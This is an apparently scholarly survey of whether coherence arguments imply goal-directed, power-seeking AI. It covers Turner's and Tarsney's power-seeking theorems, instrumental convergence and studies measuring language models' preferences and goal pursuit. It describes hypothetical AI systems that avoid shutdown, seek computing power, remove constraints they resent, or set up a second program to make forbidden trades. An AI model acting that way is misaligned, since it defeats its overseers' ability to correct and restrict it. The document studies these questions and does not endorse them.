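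A short program that prints "it twitches again" over and over predicts the twitching robot's behaviour perfectly. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the twitch with the highest utility would be far longer and no more accurate. So the robot isn't goal-directed, even though it maximises a utility function.

Suppose a delivery robot in a city with 10,000 junctions takes the shortest route from wherever it is to any address it is given. A table of its turns would need an entry for every combination of junction and address, or 100 million entries if there is one address per junction. With four possible turns, each entry takes two bits, so the table takes 200 million bits. A map of the city and a route-planning program might take less than a million bits. The shortest description of this robot is therefore very likely to mention where it is trying to go.

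The answer depends partly on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. The choice of language therefore matters only in close cases. The definition also deals with the trick of building a utility function out of a policy. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, this takes only a few extra lines of code, but the result is still slightly longer than the original policy.

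Fernandez expects goal-directed systems in this sense to seek computing power and avoid being switched off, because we predict such a system by imagining what we would do if we had its goal, and for most goals we would want both. Shah replied that this argument proves too much. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptop is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His example works against a looser version of the definition, which Fernandez also gives, under which a system seems goal-directed to someone if they predict it best by imagining that it has a goal. It works less well against the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the laptop's owner knows.

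Another commenter found Fernandez's definition hard to use. To apply it to a proposed AI system, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with what various maximisers would do. But once we knew how the system behaves, we could check directly whether it deceives people. We also can't tell from the definition which systems will satisfy it. Fernandez thinks that most systems more intelligent than us will, but leaves the argument for another post.

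The earlier point that no real machine could store a random response to every history is part of that argument. This limit excludes almost every policy. A robot that twitches left or right ten times can be in 1,023 situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or less, so only a tiny fraction of the policies have a program that short.

But Shah's agent that always chooses the option starting with "A" is still a counterexample, because its utility function can be simple too. The function might give a point for choosing the "A" option at the next opportunity and nothing for anything later. If it also gave a point for every future "A", the agent would have a reason to stay in existence and collect them. Simplicity therefore leads to goal-directedness only if the simple preferences are about the right things. Shah thinks that anyone who assumes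 an agent cares about simple things has already assumed that it is goal-directed.

A commenter under Shah's post thought that goals might still be hard to avoid, and compared a machine without them to one that understands mathematics but believes that 2 + 2 = 5, which would be harder to build than one without that exception. Shah answered that this is a reason to expect an AI's beliefs to be coherent, which is different from having a goal. The comparison works only if a lack of goals is a gap in an otherwise complete system, and a program that answers questions isn't obviously incomplete without a goal.

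### Typical goals

Even if some goals are harmless, most might not be. Turner, Smith and colleagues, whose theorem came up in the previous section, make this idea precise. Their agents move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. If we draw the rewards at random, sufficiently patient agents tend to head for the parts of the environment that leave them the most options for where to end up.

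Suppose a robot can go left and be switched off for good, or go right and settle in any of three rooms. If the rewards for these four final states are independent and random, each state is equally likely to be the best, so a patient robot goes right with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability is 99%. Alex Turner, the paper's first author, agrees that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions. The theorems show only that this isn't true of most reward functions.

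In August 2021 Turner posted a sequel, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). The robot at the fork shows what "most" could mean. The four final states can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and 18 of those rankings put a room first. The other six, which put being switched off first, are just as coherent. Coherence makes the robot follow its ranking, but the prediction that it will probably go right comes from counting the rankings.

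The prediction therefore depends on whether an AI's preferences resemble a random draw. Turner acknowledged that people don't choose reward functions at random, but thought we can still learn a lot about the underlying pressures from the theorems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the wider idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that some things, such as survival and resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests this idea by asking what a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about would do if those desires were selected at random. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow finds that some goals are convergent but power isn't one of them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the formal results, including Turner's, and according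 to Tarsney finds nothing in them that strongly supports fears of catastrophe.

Gallow also warns that power can be useful by definition, since everyone has a reason to want power if it means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up. Tarsney tries to avoid this by defining power without mentioning what the agent wants. On this definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney then considers a random agent, which maximises a randomly drawn utility function. The draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function in advance, and has zero probability of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney proves results about how such an agent chooses between two options, X and Y, under three definitions of "wider".

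| How X gives more power than Y | What a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and others too | More likely X than Y |
| X extends the range of lotteries in every direction | X, with probability 1 |
| X allows every lottery that Y allows once we relabel the outcomes, and others too | At least as likely X as Y, but sometimes no more likely |

For the top row, suppose one room has buttons that deliver an apple or a pear, and another has buttons for an apple, a pear or a quince. An agent whose favourite is the quince goes to the second room. Any other agent can get its favourite in either room, so it picks a room at random. Each fruit has a one in three chance of being the favourite, so an agent chooses the second room with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

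For the middle row, suppose that Y lets the agent pick one of three outcomes, then gives it that outcome with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. X raises the 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers each 0.25 to 0.05. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes prefers X and will take risks to get it. If the agent's utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, then Y is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 and X is worth 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925. The agent would give up Y for a gamble that has up to about a 32% chance of giving it the worst outcome and otherwise gives it X.

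The bottom row is weaker because extra options may never make a difference. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, where the third has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does. Option Y gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/3. Option X lets the agent choose either 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second, or 1/6 for the first and 2/3 for the second. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, Y becomes one of the choices under X, so X gives more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second always chooses Y, and one with the opposite preference always chooses X. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra power doesn't make an agent more likely to choose X than Y.

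Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate some familiar claims. Survival usually gives an agent more power, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information never reduces its power, because it can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power help with almost anything, though treating them as useful for every goal is an idealisation.

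But real choices usually involve trade-offs. Suppose one option guarantees the agent whichever it prefers of two outcomes, A and B. A second option lets it pick any of A, B, C and D, but delivers its pick only 60% of the time and otherwise delivers one of the other three at random. An agent that wants only C should take the second option, and one that wants only A should take the first. An agent that just wants to avoid one of the four outcomes should also take the first, since it can then avoid that outcome for certain. We can't say which option a random agent will probably choose without knowing more about which kinds of preferences are likely.

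Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this problem and still rank every pair of options. The theory is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. The agent then faces no trade-off, because no other option can offer anything that absolute power doesn't. So typicality is most informative about machines that could come close to controlling everything, and much less informative about a machine choosing between two ordinary jobs.

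The results also depend on what counts as an outcome. The robot on the table has ten twitches ahead of it and will destroy itself if it first twitches left. One complete history begins with a left twitch and 512 begin with a right twitch. If each history has an independent random utility, the robot twitches right with probability 512/513 and survives. Its later twitches, however, look like coin flips, and nobody watching them would say that it had a goal.

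Tarsney's theorems don't show that intelligent agents will have goals, because they assume an agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney expects people to build AI agents because agents that can carry out complex plans will be valuable, and is sceptical of the argument that coherence will force sufficiently optimised machines to become maximisers.

### Training that grades outcomes

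In a more recent exchange under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a commenter argued that Shah's objection misses how coherence works in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection does the same, which is why most animals behave as if they ranked the things they want. Training would eliminate an AI with an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, though such an AI is conceivable.

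The fruit trader shows why this is plausible. Suppose the trader is scored in training on the fruit and money it has at the end of each session. A trader that goes once round the circle finishes with its apple and three cents less, so it scores worse than one that refuses to trade. Training then makes it less likely to go round again.

But a trader with circular preferences gets the same grade as one that simply enjoys circular trades, so training discourages both equally, even though only the first is incoherent. Training also doesn't discourage behaviour that looks pointless but has no effect on the grade, such as twitching between swaps. And if a judge gave points for each swap, training would encourage the trader to go round in circles.

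A reply in the thread divides the argument for danger into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason not yet specified. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and power. Training on outcomes can supply the missing reason, and AI developers already train models this way, for example with reinforcement learning that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. But that reason comes from how people train AI, not from any coherence theorem.

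The person who wrote this reply strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. They still think the missing step matters, because without an airtight proof there may be room to build a safer kind of system. They also point out that one could define coherence as being effective at bringing about future outcomes. Coherent agents would then be goal-directed partly by definition.

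Another participant thought Shah's title had misled many people, since developers do now train AI systems roughly to maximise reward, and that is enough for the argument to work. This criticism is compatible with Shah's claim, and he agrees that such training will probably, though not certainly, produce strongly goal-directed systems. Training rewards behaviour, so a trader that has learned to refuse three particular swaps gets the same reward as one that has learned to value money. The two would behave differently only when offered a swap unlike any they had met in training.

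### Preferences about actions

In May 2026 a forum post argued that agents can be both competitive and coherent while caring about their own actions as well as results. It starts with a trading program that cares only about profit. As in Shah's construction, we can define a second program that values only doing what the first would do, so it is exactly as competitive. We can then change the second program's utility function so that it prefers to make no trade whenever the first would do something illegal.

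Suppose the profit-maker finds three trades in a day. Two are legal and earn $5,000 and $3,000, and the third uses stolen information and earns $20,000.

| Trade | Profit-maker | Law-abiding copy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Illegal | $20,000 | No trade |
| Legal | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $28,000 | $8,000 |

Nobody can use a money pump to exploit the law-abiding copy, because it prefers to forgo $20,000. But it earns less than the profit-maker, by an amount that depends on how often the best trade is illegal and how likely the profit-maker is to be caught. Competition would favour the law-abiding copy only if somebody punished the profit-maker.

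The copy also pursues profit fairly consistently across varied situations, so it is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, though it doesn't pursue profit by every available means. It shows that strong pursuit of a goal can coexist with limits on how the agent pursues it, whereas the twitching robot is an example of a maximiser without goals. The other example is a chess program that considers only legal moves. It can play far better than any human without ever trying to hack its opponent's computer.

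The author sees practical difficulties that may keep people from building such agents. Results are often easier to grade than actions. A trading program's profit can be measured every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One solution is to train an unrestricted agent first, then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. The author roughly estimates that this doubles the cost of training, and it does not protect people from the first agent if that one is already dangerous. Another method, called MONA, rewards an agent for its immediate results plus an overseer's opinion of its actions, which gives it less reason to plan elaborate ways of cheating.

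The author expects companies to want restricted agents, because an agent that ignores rules can cause a lot of trouble long before it is superintelligent. This reason is weaker if companies believe they are in a race, or once they hand over broad authority to AI systems.

A preference about actions might also not last. People resent some of the constraints on them, such as having to ask for permission, and regard others as part of who they are, such as wanting to be kind to a partner. An AI that resented its constraints might remove them when it got the chance. A commenter compared preferences about actions to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust may be happy to have another person do it, or to build a machine that does. Similarly, a program that merely dislikes making illegal trades could set up a second program to make them. Coherence permits this but doesn't require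 it, since the program might just as well dislike being responsible for any illegal trade.

### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

The waste argument suggests that capability and coherence should increase together. One writer on AI doubts this, because people pursue the two in such different ways. People earn money, befriend powerful people and take courses to become more capable, whereas they try to resolve their inner conflicts by going on long walks, thinking about what they have really wanted over the years, or trying something very different to see if they like it. Some people spend their whole lives resolving these conflicts and accomplish little else.

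The writer's explanation is that becoming capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, whereas becoming coherent requires knowing and changing oneself. An agent with limited computing power has to divide its effort between the two. Humans and language models also learn a huge number of tangled habits from others before they can examine any of them, which makes the habits hard to disentangle later.

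Part of the disagreement is about what coherence means. This writer means that an agent has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times. That is much stricter than the axioms, which allow an agent to want many unrelated things as long as it trades them off consistently. In one reply, coherence means not choosing something that gives you less of everything you want. By that standard, according to the reply, most effective people are coherent most of the time and didn't need a long process to become so.

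Another reply is that long, complicated tasks require consistency, whatever kind of mind does them. Such a task takes many actions in different areas, all serving the same goal, so a system that kept changing its goal couldn't complete it. AI developers want systems that can do longer tasks, so they are selecting for this consistency whether or not they think about coherence.

The writer found this more persuasive, but noted that it applies to the whole process that completes the task, which may not be the same as the mind that takes part in it. A language model could work steadily towards one user's goal in one conversation and towards an incompatible goal in the next. Each run would be strongly goal-directed, but the model would carry no goal from one run to the next.

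## What do measurements on AI systems show?

When language models choose between pairs of outcomes, their choices fit a single ranking quite well, and the fit improves as models become more capable. But in one careful test, models wrote no better when good work would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. So the evidence that models rank outcomes consistently is stronger than the evidence that these rankings guide what they do. Most of the studies below examine either a model's choices or its performance at a task. Few check whether a model's actions fit preferences and beliefs that researchers have identified in some other way, which is what Grace's claim is about.

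### Scoring behaviour

Any measure of coherence has to deal with Shah's construction, which shows that every policy counts as perfectly coherent if researchers may attribute any utility function to the agent. Two papers from 2024 avoid this problem by limiting what the utility function can depend on.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score an agent by how much better we can predict its actions if we assume it has a certain goal. The prediction comes from a noisy maximiser, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

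MEG = max over β of E[ln p(a) − ln(1/n)],

where a is the action the agent takes, p(a) is the probability that the noisy maximiser gives to that action, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If the agent makes several choices, their terms add up.)

Their example is a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The noisy maximiser that best predicts this mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident, and it also scores 0.69 because β can be negative.

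If we don't know the agent's goal, we can take the highest goal-directedness score over every utility function of some chosen variables. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if those variables include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore exclude actions and let utility depend only on variables such as the agent's position.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One is to pick any policy, with equal probability. The other is to draw a random reward function and then pick a policy that is optimal for it. The score of a policy π is

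G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

A score above 1 means that the policy is more common among maximisers than among policies in general.

We can try both measures on the earlier example of an agent that starts in a red or a blue room and chooses where to end up. The agent has four possible policies, so a random draw picks each with probability 1/4. If only the final room has value, a maximiser always ends in the room it values more. Half of all reward functions give red the higher value, so always ending in red has a score of (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. Staying put is optimal only if the rooms have the same value, which has probability zero, so its score is 0.

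| Policy | G, if only the final room matters | MEG, if only the final room matters | G, if the starting room matters too | MEG, if the starting room matters too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always end in red | 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Always end in blue | 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

With the narrower set of outcomes, both measures pick out the policies that are coherent under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. If value can also depend on where the agent started, all four policies get the same score. Someone still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter, as Ngo argued.

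### Results in toy environments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. They varied how often the agent acted at random, from 10% to 90% of the time. As its moves became more random, its score fell towards zero, whether they used the true goal or searched for the best-fitting utility function over squares.

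They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to succeed. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular.

Xu and Rivera's ratio is hard to calculate directly, so they train a classifier to estimate which of two methods produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.75 that the policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. They used 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy ended up repeating an action that kept it in the same state. Policies that were optimal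 for some reward function did this less often, and they tended to pass through states with more exits. This fits Turner's results about optimal policies and power.

Xu and Rivera also tested their classifiers in a simulated taxi game. They took policies that had learned to deliver passengers and changed 70 to 80 of their actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The damaged policies were no longer optimal for any assignment of value to distant outcomes, but the classifiers gave them roughly the same scores as before. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that their classifiers were measuring something else.

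These experiments test only behaviour. Xu and Rivera also tried a version that examines a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, using feedback on either a few fragments of the text or all of it, as a stand-in for sparse and dense rewards. A classifier could then distinguish the copies by their activations, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. So the kind of feedback affects the model's activations, but it doesn't follow that a model trained with sparser feedback is more goal-directed.

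### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random is optimal. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, because its actions make no difference to whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get in this grid, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and the behaviour of a mouse that can't succeed provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

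Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Offering it bread would help distinguish these goals, but one could always think of more specific goals that fit the results equally well. Other agents add a practical difficulty. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and calculating it soon becomes unmanageable.

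Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the agent solves the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a mouse could reliably find cheese by searching for anything yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because that method used activations instead of weights and compared copies of a single model.

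They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself, and suggest studying agents in realistic simulations instead. They seem right that a score is relative to a choice of outcomes. But once we decide that only the final room matters, staying put objectively fits no preference for one room over the other. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) aims to combine tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the model, since a capable system with the wrong goals may still behave well when doing so serves those goals.

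### Do a language model's choices fit together?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. (A model that always answers "A" would therefore come out as indifferent.)

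They then looked for utilities that would predict these choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for noise. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Because the fit uses only some of the choices, the rest can show how well it predicts.

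More capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, made choices that were easier to predict in this way. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes were circular, compared with the 25% expected if a model tossed a coin for every pair.

The experiment also tested whether models' preferences fit together with their beliefs. A model's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing. Its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to its average utility for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. More capable models came closer to both patterns. In 20 two-step scenarios, the value they gave a starting situation also matched more closely the values they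 gave its likely endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

These results concern more than the weak sense of coherence, in which some utility function always fits. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, so a model's choices could have failed to fit any utility function over those outcomes, and weaker models' choices often did. But the results measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether its actions serve its preferences.

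Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, to look for the utilities inside the models. For the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. A probe can show that a model's activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to choose. Researchers could test that by altering the relevant activations and seeing whether the choices change.

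They came closest to testing action with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and less capable models did so less often. This links two ways of asking about preferences, but in both the model only says what it would choose.

A model that ranks options consistently may still be inconsistent about how much each is worth. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, then $10 should compensate them for swapping the lamp for the clock. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. These judgements were about another person's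 preferences, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika's results about the models' own, but they do show that a model's numerical answers can be incoherent.

### Different wording, different preferences

Some apparent preferences depend on how a question is worded. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which a voter's own interests could conflict with the group's. The models chose a particular option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under the other.

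Under Broome's rule, a change of wording is no reason to count two outcomes as different, so a model that reverses its choice looks incoherent. But the best vote depends on how others will vote, and the wording may have changed what the models expected. Their credences could then have changed while their preferences stayed the same. A test that recorded only votes couldn't show which had changed, just as the neighbour couldn't infer someone's credence in rain from seeing an umbrella.

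A similar problem affected research on the trolley dilemma, the question of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. An earlier study had suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models were more likely than its other models to choose to divert the trolley. Its prompt named the dilemma without describing it and used the question "Should I pull the lever?", which may lead a model to refuse or to say what the user wants to hear. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reworded the prompt to avoid these problems. GPT-4o then gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time, as the reasoning models did.

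Forcing a model to choose can also make its preferences look more complete than they are. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It compared the principles a model endorses in general terms (its stated preferences) with those implied by its decisions in detailed scenarios (its revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) adapted this distinction from economics.

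Mahajan and colleagues sometimes let models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked about values in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48% of the time, and some always did. When the neutral answers were left out, the remaining stated preferences better predicted the models' forced choices in the scenarios. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings of values rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But when models could also give neutral answers in the scenarios, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices remained.

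Forced choices may create some of the completeness that researchers then find. But a neutral answer doesn't necessarily show a preferential gap, because the model might be exactly indifferent or the question might give too little detail. Researchers could test for a gap by making one option slightly better and asking again.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried telling each model its own stated ranking before giving it the scenarios, which often made its decisions fit the ranking less well. Their study is closer to Grace's claim than a study of choices alone, because it compares two separate sources of evidence about preferences. But the revealed preferences are still answers about what to do in imaginary situations.

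### Do models work for what they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure with seven newer models and found similarly consistent rankings. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

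The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a change in quality. A win rate of 50% means a change made no difference.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer instead of "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
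| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome clearly improved the writing in none of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while the appeal to try hard did so in 25. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing preferences, beliefs and behaviour together. A model that wants an outcome and believes that better writing makes it more likely has a reason to write better. If it doesn't write better, its behaviour doesn't fit that preference and belief, unless something else outweighs them.

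But Zhou and Ackerman measured the models' preferences and not their beliefs. A model might not believe that the sponsor exists, and then it would be coherent for it to write equally well in both versions. The result for harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this explanation, since the models did write worse when success would fund something harmful. However, safety training could have taught the models to write worse in response to harmful phrases, whether or not they believe the sponsor exists.

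A model might also want even the low-ranked outcome, and so do its best in both cases. This is less plausible, because models wrote no better when offered preferred outcomes than when offered nothing, yet they did write better when urged to try hard. The simplest explanation is that the rankings describe how models answer questions about outcomes and have little influence on how well they write.

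Other behaviour may be more closely connected to preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Giving advice and refusing requests are choices between options, so they resemble the original questions more than writing an essay does.

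### Do more capable models pursue goals more?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that someone has given it. (Shah is a co-author.) Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the model's abilities − random performance).

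Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model could average 19 cm given how well it can measure blocks. If it averages 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.5. A model that could average only 17 cm would score 1 for the same towers. The score therefore distinguishes a model that doesn't fully use its ability from one that has less ability.

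To estimate those abilities, the researchers gave models each part of the task separately. Measurements of the blocks were noisy, so repeating them gave better estimates. Models took fewer measurements when they needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing.

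Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of the model. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully so.

This method compares a model's behaviour with a goal and abilities that the researchers know independently. But the goal comes from the prompt, and a model that also prefers short answers might coherently stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given models competing aims like this. They also didn't measure how coherent the models' preferences were, so their results can't show whether more coherent models pursue goals more strongly.

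Mazeika's results bear more directly on that claim, because the models with more consistent rankings also named their top-ranked option more often in open-ended answers. Mahajan and colleagues found a similar pattern with only one of their three methods, where the more capable of 16 models had stated preferences that better matched their forced choices. More capable models are better at many things, so these comparisons can't show that coherence itself makes a model pursue goals. A more informative test would be to make one model's preferences more consistent and see whether its behaviour changes.

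### Are the errors systematic or random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1, although its total error is smaller.

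This is a different property from obeying the axioms. A fruit trader that goes round the same circle of trades every time has circular preferences, but its behaviour has no variance, so any error it makes counts as perfectly coherent. An agent that is indifferent between two answers can choose between them at random without breaking any axiom. The study measures only behaviour, against a target that the researchers chose.

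The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

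The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions they became more random or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (random error), so they seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

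This doesn't necessarily conflict with the argument that long tasks select for consistency, because developers can reduce randomness without changing a model's goals. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making another. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also made most of them slightly less random, perhaps because they had more chances to correct mistakes.

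A rising share of random error also doesn't mean that a model is becoming less reliable. If a model goes from 50 random and 50 systematic errors to eight random and two systematic ones, the random share rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model makes fewer errors of both kinds.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a clear correct answer, where they think training rewarded roughly the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would get better at whatever its training rewarded.
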